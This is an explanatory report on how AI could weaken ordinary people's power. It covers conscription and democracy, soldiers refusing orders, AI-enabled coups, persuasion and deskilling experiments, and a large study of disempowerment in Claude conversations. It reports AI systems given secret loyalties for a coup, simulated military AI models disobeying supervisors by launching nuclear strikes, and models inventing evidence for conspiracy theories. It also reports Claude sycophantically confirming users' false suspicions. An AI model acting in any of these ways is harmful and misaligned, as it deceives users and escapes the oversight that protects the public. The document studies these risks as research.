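*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) models how war could lead an elite to share power. Conscripts are of little use unless they fight hard, so the elite has to offer them something. Suppose a soldier would accept the extra danger of fighting hard for a reward worth 30 to him, and the elite promises him 50 after the war. If he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the elite will keep its word, the promise is worth 25 to him and he holds back. If he would have a vote after the war, he might put the chance at 80 percent. The promise would then be worth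 40, so he would fight hard.

In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite concedes the vote only when the foreign threat is moderate. A small threat brings ordinary people nothing. A very large threat makes the elite's promises of money believable on their own, so people may get the money without the vote.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) examines conscription and voting rights around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. Countries with conscription were more likely to give more men the vote, but only during wars. Britain, for example, introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to all adult men in 1918. Conscription had no connection with other aspects of democracy, so it helps explain when some men gained the vote, but not why countries had elections, independent courts or a free press.

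Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found a similar pattern in taxes when they studied 20 countries over two centuries for their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016). Countries that raised mass armies for the world wars increased taxes on the rich much more than those that did not. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Governments needed money for war, and Scheve and Stasavage think they took so much of it from the rich for reasons of fairness. Many people felt that if the state conscripted poor men's sons, it should "conscript" rich men's wealth as well. Scheve and Stasavage found little evidence that giving more people the vote was enough to bring high taxes on the rich.

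Armies began to need fewer people long before modern AI. In a study with Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue that railways made mass armies possible and that precision weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and between 1980 and 1988 its top income tax rate fell from 70 to 28 percent, though the tax cuts had many other causes. Americans kept the vote, as did the British and French when their countries abandoned conscription. This counts against the idea that democracy collapses as soon as a state no longer needs a mass army. But these states still relied on professional soldiers, who could refuse to turn their weapons on the public.

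### When soldiers refuse to fire

The Shah of Iran needed his people's taxes less than most rulers do because oil provided most of his government's revenue. He spent much of that revenue on an army of about 400,000. But he still needed workers to produce the oil and soldiers to obey him.

Protests against the Shah spread through Iran during 1978. On 8 September soldiers fired on a crowd in Jaleh Square in Tehran and killed dozens of people. The protests continued, and in the autumn oil workers went on strike. Within weeks oil production fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. In December millions of people marched in cities across the country. Many of the soldiers facing them were conscripts who shared their religion and background. The marchers gave the soldiers flowers and appealed to them not to shoot. Some soldiers deserted, and at one barracks in Tehran soldiers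 shot their own officers.

The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979. By then, according to some estimates, around a thousand soldiers were deserting every day. On 9 February air force technicians mutinied at a base in Tehran. When the Imperial Guard attacked them, civilians and guerrillas joined the fighting and seized weapons from the armouries. On 11 February the generals declared the army neutral and ordered their troops back to barracks, and the government collapsed the same day.

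Many Iranians had marched for freedom, but they did not get it. The new rulers created their own armed force, the Revolutionary Guards, and used it against their opponents. The soldiers' refusal had removed the Shah, but other people decided how Iran would be governed afterward.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They estimated that a nonviolent campaign was 46 times as likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. If this figure refers to odds, as such estimates usually do, a campaign with a 9 percent chance of success would have a chance of about 82 percent after defections. But soldiers are more likely to change sides when a government already seems to be losing, so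 defections probably caused only part of the difference.

Soldiers can also help a protest without openly changing sides. In the Philippines in 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos's commanders repeatedly ordered a marine colonel to shell a camp held by rebel officers and surrounded by huge crowds of civilians. The colonel kept answering that he was still positioning his guns. Marcos fled the country the next day.

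Rulers' need for human soldiers often fails to protect the public. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order. Rulers also choose forces that are less likely to sympathise with the public. When Bahrain's Sunni royal family faced mostly Shia protesters in 2011, it had already recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad, and it called in troops from Saudi Arabia. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, which suggests that governments had become better at resisting them even with human forces.

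### Forces that obey one person

A person who wants to seize power today needs help from many officers, soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove this protection by taking over much of these people's work.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appeared to serve everyone. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

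Suppose a president illegally orders 20 army units to fire on a crowd, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

*0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12*

or 12 percent. If all 20 units run on copies of one AI system that has a 10 percent chance of refusing, they will all make the same choice, and the chance that all obey is 90 percent. With three AI systems that decide independently, it is about 73 percent. Human soldiers influence one another, so their choices are not really independent either. But the example shows why it might help to buy military AI from several suppliers, which is among the measures that Davidson and his co-authors recommend.

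They also recommend building AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Such a system might protect people better than soldiers do, because it would not fear punishment or hate the protesters. But whoever controls the system could change its instructions. A government might be able to update every drone it owned in an afternoon, far faster than the Shah could have retrained hundreds of thousands of conscripts. The protection would therefore depend on who could approve an update and whether anyone else could check it.

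An automated army might also disobey its own commanders in ways that protect nobody. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which some older AI models, acting as military decision-makers, disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

Rulers still need soldiers. Fujimoto and Benz report that the number of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea is growing and that arms manufacturers have partnered with leading AI companies. But people still launch, supply and repair most of these weapons and choose many of their targets. In 2025 both sides in Ukraine used huge numbers of drones, yet the Ukrainian army was still badly short of infantry. General-purpose robots are even further from replacing people. As of late 2026, companies are testing humanoid robots on factory lines, mostly for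 simple handling jobs, but no country has robots that could replace its soldiers or police on the streets.

International agreements could limit automated forces, but it would be hard to check whether governments complied. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No similar measurement can show what an AI system will do. Citizens would face the same problem at home, because they could count their government's drones without knowing whose orders the drones would follow in a crisis.

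### Power stations, data centres and factories

Workers who control essential machines can have physical influence without weapons. In May 1974 Protestant workers in Northern Ireland went on strike against a government that Protestants and Catholics shared. Power station workers cut the electricity supply, and the British army had too few technicians to run the stations itself. Armed groups supported the strike by blocking roads and threatening people who tried to go to work. The government fell after two weeks, although an elected assembly supported it.

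The historian Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal once gave workers a great deal of this influence. A country that ran on coal needed many miners and railway workers, who could stop its energy supply. Oil needs fewer workers because pipelines and tankers carry it, so governments and companies that switched to oil could resist workers' demands more easily. Iran's oil workers nevertheless helped defeat the Shah, so a small workforce can still be powerful if nobody can replace it.

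A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city but needs only a few hundred permanent staff. If AI systems and robots eventually did those jobs too, there would be no workers left who could shut it down by going on strike. People outside would still have some influence, since residents can oppose planning permission and the grid operator can refuse a connection. They have the most influence before construction begins, because a finished data centre with its own power station and guards depends much less on its neighbours.

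Drago and Laine expect land, energy, factories and data centres to stay valuable in an automated economy, because powerful organisations will need them whatever their aims are. Owning these things gives someone physical influence only if that person can keep them running or shut them down. A government whose troops occupy a power station's control room can do either without owning the station.

Robot armies also need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which could limit a ruler who did not depend on human soldiers. One company in Taiwan currently makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can supply. Foreign governments could stop supplying a dictator who used robots against the public. But they would do so for their own reasons, and a country with a complete supply chain of its own would not need their supplies.

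### Do people need to control force themselves?

Whoever commands the strongest force in a country can take away most other kinds of influence. Soldiers can close a parliament or a newspaper and seize a company's assets. The Cherokee won their case in the Supreme Court but still lost their land because nobody with troops would enforce the ruling.

But people can be safe without commanding any force. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, after a short civil war, and has held regular elections ever since. It has police, and it relies on treaties and friendly countries for its defence. Norway has an army, but voters do not command it directly. They are safe because the army obeys an elected government, and because a prime minister who tried to use it against them would need help from thousands of people who would probably refuse.

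People therefore need limits on how anyone can use force more than they need to hold force themselves. Their votes and property can survive if no single person can send in the army and those who command it accept the decisions of courts and voters. If one person controls forces that never refuse an order, votes and property last only as long as that person allows. Physical influence is not enough either, as Iranians found when they brought down the Shah and then lived under another dictatorship.

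The other kinds of influence also help decide who controls force. Iranian conscripts deserted partly because protesters had convinced them that the Shah's orders were wrong. Protesters could not persuade a drone this way, so they would have to rely on laws about what military AI may do and on inspectors who could check its instructions. Legislatures can pass those laws most safely while armies are still mostly human, because soldiers could refuse to follow a president who ignored the laws.

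## Experiments on whether people keep their own judgement when they rely on AI

Laws about what military AI may do are of little use unless someone can tell whether a system follows them. Most other protections also depend on people's judgement. A woman whose government halved her payment could vote against it, but she probably won't if an AI system that explains the budget convinces her the cut was unavoidable. A shareholder who misunderstands a company may back the wrong directors, and soldiers who believe a false report may fire on a peaceful crowd. Epistemic influence may therefore come first, because people who cannot tell what is happening cannot use votes, money or force in their own interest.

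AI could weaken people's judgement in three ways that are easy to confuse: they could lose skills, trust AI when it is wrong, or change their values. For example, a doctor who has stopped reading scans may no longer be able to find a tumour without help. Even a doctor who still has that skill may accept an AI's wrong reading. A doctor may also come to care less about whether patients understand their treatment, because the system she works with counts time spent on explanations as wasted.

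| Loss | How an experiment could detect it | What experiments have covered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Take the AI away and compare people with others who never had it | Minutes to months of AI use |
| Misplaced trust | Give people wrong advice or false claims and see whether they notice | Mostly single sessions |
| Changed values | Follow what people care about for years | Opinions on single issues, for up to ten months |

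### How far a conversation moves opinions

Most of the large persuasion experiments have the same basic design. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with an AI that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. The researchers compare their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

To find out what makes an AI persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, although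 many people fear personalised propaganda most.

Models that the researchers told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a model small enough to run on a laptop to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A small group could therefore build a persuasive AI too.

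Lin and colleagues tested AI on voters before the 2024 American presidential election. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. It puts the usual effect of political advertising on people's choice of candidate at less than one percentage point. The AI had more effect on people who had opposed its candidate. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points before their countries' 2025 elections, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). A shift of a few points in how warmly someone regards a candidate often leaves their vote unchanged. Nature Asia (2025) also points out that the participants knew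 the AI would try to persuade them, and voters outside an experiment can end the conversation when they like.

AI is now more persuasive in writing than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they did not clearly improve.

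The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Without that limit, it replied within a second, wrote nearly 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. Its advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, not from understanding people better.

Most of the effect fades. About a third of the shift among American voters remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 percent of the shift that GPT-4o caused in the 2025 British experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the contest with human persuaders, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to almost nothing.

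A single conversation therefore changes most people's opinions very little in the long run, but many people talk to AI every day. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points, and 40 percent of the total shift remains after each month. With one conversation a month, the shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. Nobody has shown that the effects add up like this, and people might become harder to persuade.

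Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its own supporters to act even if it persuaded no one else. However, signing a petition takes very little effort, and the researchers paid people to take part.

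### Does truth have an advantage?

Talking to AI does not necessarily improve people's judgement, because AI can persuade them of false things as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Nearly all the theories were false. In the first experiment, an AI without its usual safeguards argued either for or against the theory. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it. The same model with its usual safeguards had similar effects.

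People rated the AI's arguments higher when it misled them than when it corrected them, and their trust in AI rose more. But large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. When the AI argued against a theory, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. After a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

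In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11. The increase was small partly because the AI sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend a theory, it could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

Truthful AI can therefore improve people's beliefs, but developers have to choose to build it. When the researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against them. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied.

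People cannot easily tell when an AI is making false claims. In the contest with the debaters, listeners were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). The factual claims that made AI persuasive were also often wrong. In the 2025 British experiments, 81 percent of the AI's claims were accurate overall, but telling the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced its accuracy from 78 to 62 percent.

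False claims do not seem to help an AI persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the voter experiments, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. An AI that produces as many claims as it can may simply make more mistakes. If so, developers could make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive, but those who cared only about persuasion would have little reason to do so.

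Labelling messages as AI-generated is a weak defence against persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, messages written by AI moved people's views on policy by 9.7 points, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no clear difference. Whether people think the AI is biased matters more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was biased. A warning about bias could therefore help people resist a slanted AI, but a politician could also falsely accuse a truthful AI of bias and make it less effective at correcting people's mistakes.

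### What people can do once the AI is gone

In the best-known experiment on lost skill, Bastani and colleagues (2025) let some high-school students practise mathematics with an AI that would answer anything they asked. According to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), these students did better than others during practice, but later did worse on their own than students who had never had AI. An AI tutor that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm.

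AI help can also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 fraction problems with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. Experiments with reading tasks had similar results, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. The fraction experiment may exaggerate the harm because the researchers excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but weak participants with AI could have avoided exclusion by submitting its answers.

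Results for adults learning new skills are similar. Shen and Tamkin gave an AI assistant to some of 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that those with the assistant understood the material less well and were worse at finding errors, especially if they had used it passively. They were not significantly faster either. In a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, AI did help people with data science tasks, but those results show what they could do with AI, not what they had learned.

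People who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. The help may have held them back, or they may have asked for it because they were already finding the puzzles harder.

Some kinds of AI help do no visible harm to people's own judgement. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites one experiment in which people did no worse after losing their AI assistant. In another, the AI contrasted its recommendation with an alternative instead of only justifying its own choice, and people then made better decisions alone.

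Experienced professionals have more skill to lose. A 2025 observational study followed 19 experienced Polish endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, whose hospitals had introduced an AI that points out possible growths. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that when these doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards.

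The researchers did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. It adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that their detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline.

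A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped. Given the size of the trial, the true figure afterwards could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 31 percent, so a large loss of skill is unlikely but a small one is possible.

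The Norwegian trial was not randomised either, because every doctor went through the three periods in the same order. Experienced doctors did not find more growths with AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Less experienced doctors found more with AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors were no better after the period with AI than before it.

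### When people trust the wrong answer

Doctors can keep their skills and still follow bad advice from AI. In studies that Sánchez reviews, doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Wrong advice misled even doctors trained in how AI works.

People can also trust AI too little. In a randomised trial, doctors who could consult an older model, GPT-4, scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors would probably have done better by accepting more of its advice. Relying on AI helped in a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent.

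A good AI can hide the fact that its users have lost their skill. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, and a person accepts all its correct answers and puts right a fraction *c* of its mistakes. Together they are right with probability

*p + (1 − p)·c*

If an AI is right in 95 percent of cases, a skilled person who catches 60 percent of its mistakes raises the result to 98 percent. A person who catches none leaves it at 95 percent, and a busy hospital might not notice the difference. If a faulty update reduces the AI's accuracy to 70 percent, the skilled person still gets 88 percent right, while the other gets only 70. The loss of skill becomes obvious only when the AI fails, which is when people need that skill most. The same would be true if someone deliberately altered the AI.

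Costello and colleagues found that people who said they trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Experience with AI may help people resist its influence, but the frequent users had chosen to use AI and may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

None of these experiments directly measures a lasting change in values. Someone may stop supporting a new prison after reading that it would cost twice as much as she thought, while still caring about the same things. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to follow people for years and find out what they want when they agree on the facts. Records of real conversations cover longer periods, but they rarely show what people would have believed without AI. Kulveit's worry that whoever produces most of a culture will shape what people want therefore remains largely untested.

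### Does weakened judgement come before other losses?

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people would lose the ability to challenge AI before they noticed they had lost power. In this account, AI systems choose which problems reach a government's attention, and they favour urgent, upsetting ones. Careful human discussion then seems too slow, so officials leave more decisions to AI. The analysts who used to study long-term problems move to crisis work or leave. Eventually nobody in the government knows enough to contest what the AI recommends. Elections continue and officials keep their formal power, but they no longer have effective power.

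Rebuilding that expertise would take years and compete for money with the next emergency. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls within 15 to 20 years to a level from which it cannot recover, or within 25 to 35 years if governments create procedures for contesting AI decisions. These time ranges depend on the equations Sahoo chose, not on measurements of any real government.

Judgement might also weaken before people delegate much to AI. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. Most people had then used chatbots for a few months at most. People who struggle with long texts may hand over difficult decisions to AI sooner and check fewer of its answers. But literacy is only a rough guide to judgement, and the survey does not show whether people with weak literacy rely more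 on AI.

The economic loss could also come first and cause the epistemic one. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to spend less on education once human work is worth less. Many people in history have also kept their good judgement and still lost their other kinds of influence. The Cherokee knew that Georgia wanted their land, and Black Southerners knew why registrars rejected them, but they lacked the votes or armed force to act on what they knew.

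A broader objection is that people have always relied on others' knowledge. Few people could check the decisions of their pilot or surgeon. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, studies of earlier technologies, taken together, point against lasting skill loss, though aviation gives some reason for concern. Many lost skills also do not matter. Most people can no longer shoe a horse, for example, but this gives nobody power over them.

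The objection is convincing for tools that do one job and whose errors soon become obvious. A driver whose satellite navigation sends her into a field knows that something is wrong. The objection is less convincing for a single AI that advises a minister on taxes, predicts what those taxes will do and later reports whether they worked. The minister would then have no separate source to check whether the AI had made a mistake.

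### What makes reliance safe

A patient who knows nothing about surgery is still fairly safe, because other doctors see the results of the operation, she can ask for a second opinion, and she can go to a different hospital. Relying on AI could be safe for the same reasons if people have independent checks, competing sources of advice and the ability to switch advisers.

An independent check compares an AI's answer with something the AI did not produce. Anyone can check a weather forecast the next day, but a ten-year forecast of a tax's effect on growth is much harder to check. The corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments worked because the researchers knew the first AI had misled people. A second copy of the same model might repeat the first one's mistake, so some people have to keep practising the task without AI. Britain could drop its exam-grading algorithm in 2020 because teachers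 still knew how to assess pupils.

Keeping such people costs money. Sahoo proposes that governments reserve some major decisions for human discussion and protect the budgets of bodies that study long-term problems, even if this is slower and less efficient. Professionals can take a cheaper precaution by reaching their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Sánchez describes this as a better way for doctors to rely on AI, but treats its benefits as a hypothesis.

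Rival sources help most when their errors and interests differ. In the voter experiments, AI moved people towards whichever candidate it supported, so the effects of AI systems on both sides might partly cancel out. But listeners who cannot spot false claims may favour whichever side makes more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone could use the most persuasive AI, the companies that built it could decide which positions it argues for. Ten advice services that all run on one company's model therefore offer less protection than three models from companies with different owners.

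People must also be able to leave an AI adviser they no longer trust. This is easy for someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe, but harder for someone whose AI has years of her medical and financial records, or for a ministry that could not pay pensions while it replaced its system. Governments could require AI companies to let customers take their records with them, and ministries could keep a second supplier ready.

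People's ability to keep their own judgement depends partly on the other kinds of influence. A second opinion costs money, and voters may have to stop a government from banning AI systems that criticise it. The woman whose payment was halved could find out whether the cut was necessary if she could afford an independent adviser and the government published the figures. If the government supplied the only AI she was allowed to use, she would have to rely on that AI to explain the government's decision.

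## What records of AI use, work and elections show so far

Most experiments on AI and judgement follow people for an hour or less, in situations researchers design. Records of ordinary life cover more people, who use AI as they like. As of December 2026, these records include private conversations, national accounts, interviews at a few dozen companies and an American election. None of them measures influence directly, so it is often debatable what a high or low figure means.

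### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI use affects people's judgement. The researchers analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment.

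They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might ask the AI to write her comment to the planners, then send the comment without noticing that it misstates her view.

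This definition covers only part of epistemic influence. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her values is not disempowered under it, although she can do very little. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered by that loss.

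A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, that is, whether a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Possible effect | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
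| Value judgements that are not the person's own | The person systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the person's values | The person leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for computer code, leaving 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these. In a test on 50 conversations, its ratings exactly matched a human's 74 percent of the time and were within one level 96 percent of the time.

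That test included an unusually large number of severe cases, so it can't show how often the model raised a false alarm in ordinary use. The study counted about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for false beliefs. If the model had wrongly labeled just half a percent of the 110,233 conversations as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A separate check found that the first model also missed cases, discarding about 12 percent of the conversations that the second would have rated moderate or severe. The rates are therefore rough, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

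The differences between topics are large enough to be more reliable. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three effects, compared with about 5 percent of those about health and less than 1 percent of those about software. Rates were also higher among people in distress.

Claude misled people more often by agreeing too eagerly with their suspicions, for example that relatives and colleagues were conspiring against them, than by inventing facts, which was rare. It also wrote complete messages to partners and family members, which people seemed to send unchanged. People usually asked for these judgments and messages and seldom questioned them. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, researchers told the AI which position to argue for.

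Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, people had done something that did not reflect their values, often sending a message Claude had written. Some regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never go back and tell it.

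If people had 100 million conversations a day with an assistant like this one, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for false beliefs, even though the rate is low. These data don't show how many people that would affect, because the researchers could not link one person's conversations together. Over time, it could be many people who each had one such conversation, or a much smaller number who had one every day.

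### Why people like bad advice

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment higher than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

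This matters because companies use people's preferences to train AI, and a company that rewarded its AI only for answers that got a thumbs up could make it worse for users. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the answers people will favour, on 360 artificial conversations. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

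Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. It rose even within personal topics, so more people discussing their private lives can't fully explain the increase. However, who gave ratings, or why, may have changed. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are risky and 40 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 10, the risky share rises to 5 out of 70, or about 7 percent, even though the number of risky conversations stays the same.

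The study also doesn't compare Claude with other sources of advice. Friends call people's partners toxic too, and without Claude, some people would have asked an astrologer. To find out whether AI makes people's judgement worse, researchers would need to know what similar people believed and did without it.

Surveys show how many people might be exposed to such effects. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or using AI had made them lonelier.

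These figures don't show how often young people ask for advice, what it is about or whether they follow it. Someone who once asked which shoes to buy counts the same as someone who asks every night whether to leave home. Only about 20 percent of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* reports that in American surveys by the research institute RAND, the share of adolescents and young adults who asked chatbots for advice when they were sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from about 13 percent in early 2025 to 19 percent in a later survey.

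### Workers' share of income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

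The 49.6 percent includes only what employers pay their employees. The labour share that people often quote, about 60 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), usually adds an estimate of what self-employed people, such as plumbers and shopkeepers, earn from their work. Some measures also leave out the income that firms need to replace worn-out machines and buildings, because neither workers nor owners can spend it. Because of these differences, the gap between the two figures doesn't show that labour's share has collapsed.

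Suppose an economy has a total income of $100. Employees receive $50, the self-employed earn $5 from their work, and replacing worn-out equipment takes $17. The labour share could then be any of these:

| Measure | Calculation | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay only | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| With self-employed people's work | 55 / 100 | 55% |
| The same, without the cost of replacing equipment | 55 / 83 | 66% |

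Some reports also confuse the totals. The headline of Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) uses GDP instead of gross domestic income. This makes little difference, because they are two ways of measuring the same total, and it matters much less than whose earnings count as pay.

Workers' share has nevertheless fallen when measured the same way over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low in a series that covers businesses outside farming and includes the self-employed. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes Barr, a Federal Reserve official, as saying in a speech that this share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

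The decline began two decades before companies used generative AI, so the technology can't have started it. Economists have also blamed competition from imports, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large firms. The latest fall partly reflects a surge in profits. Corporate earnings rose 23 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while GDP grew 6 percent before adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026).

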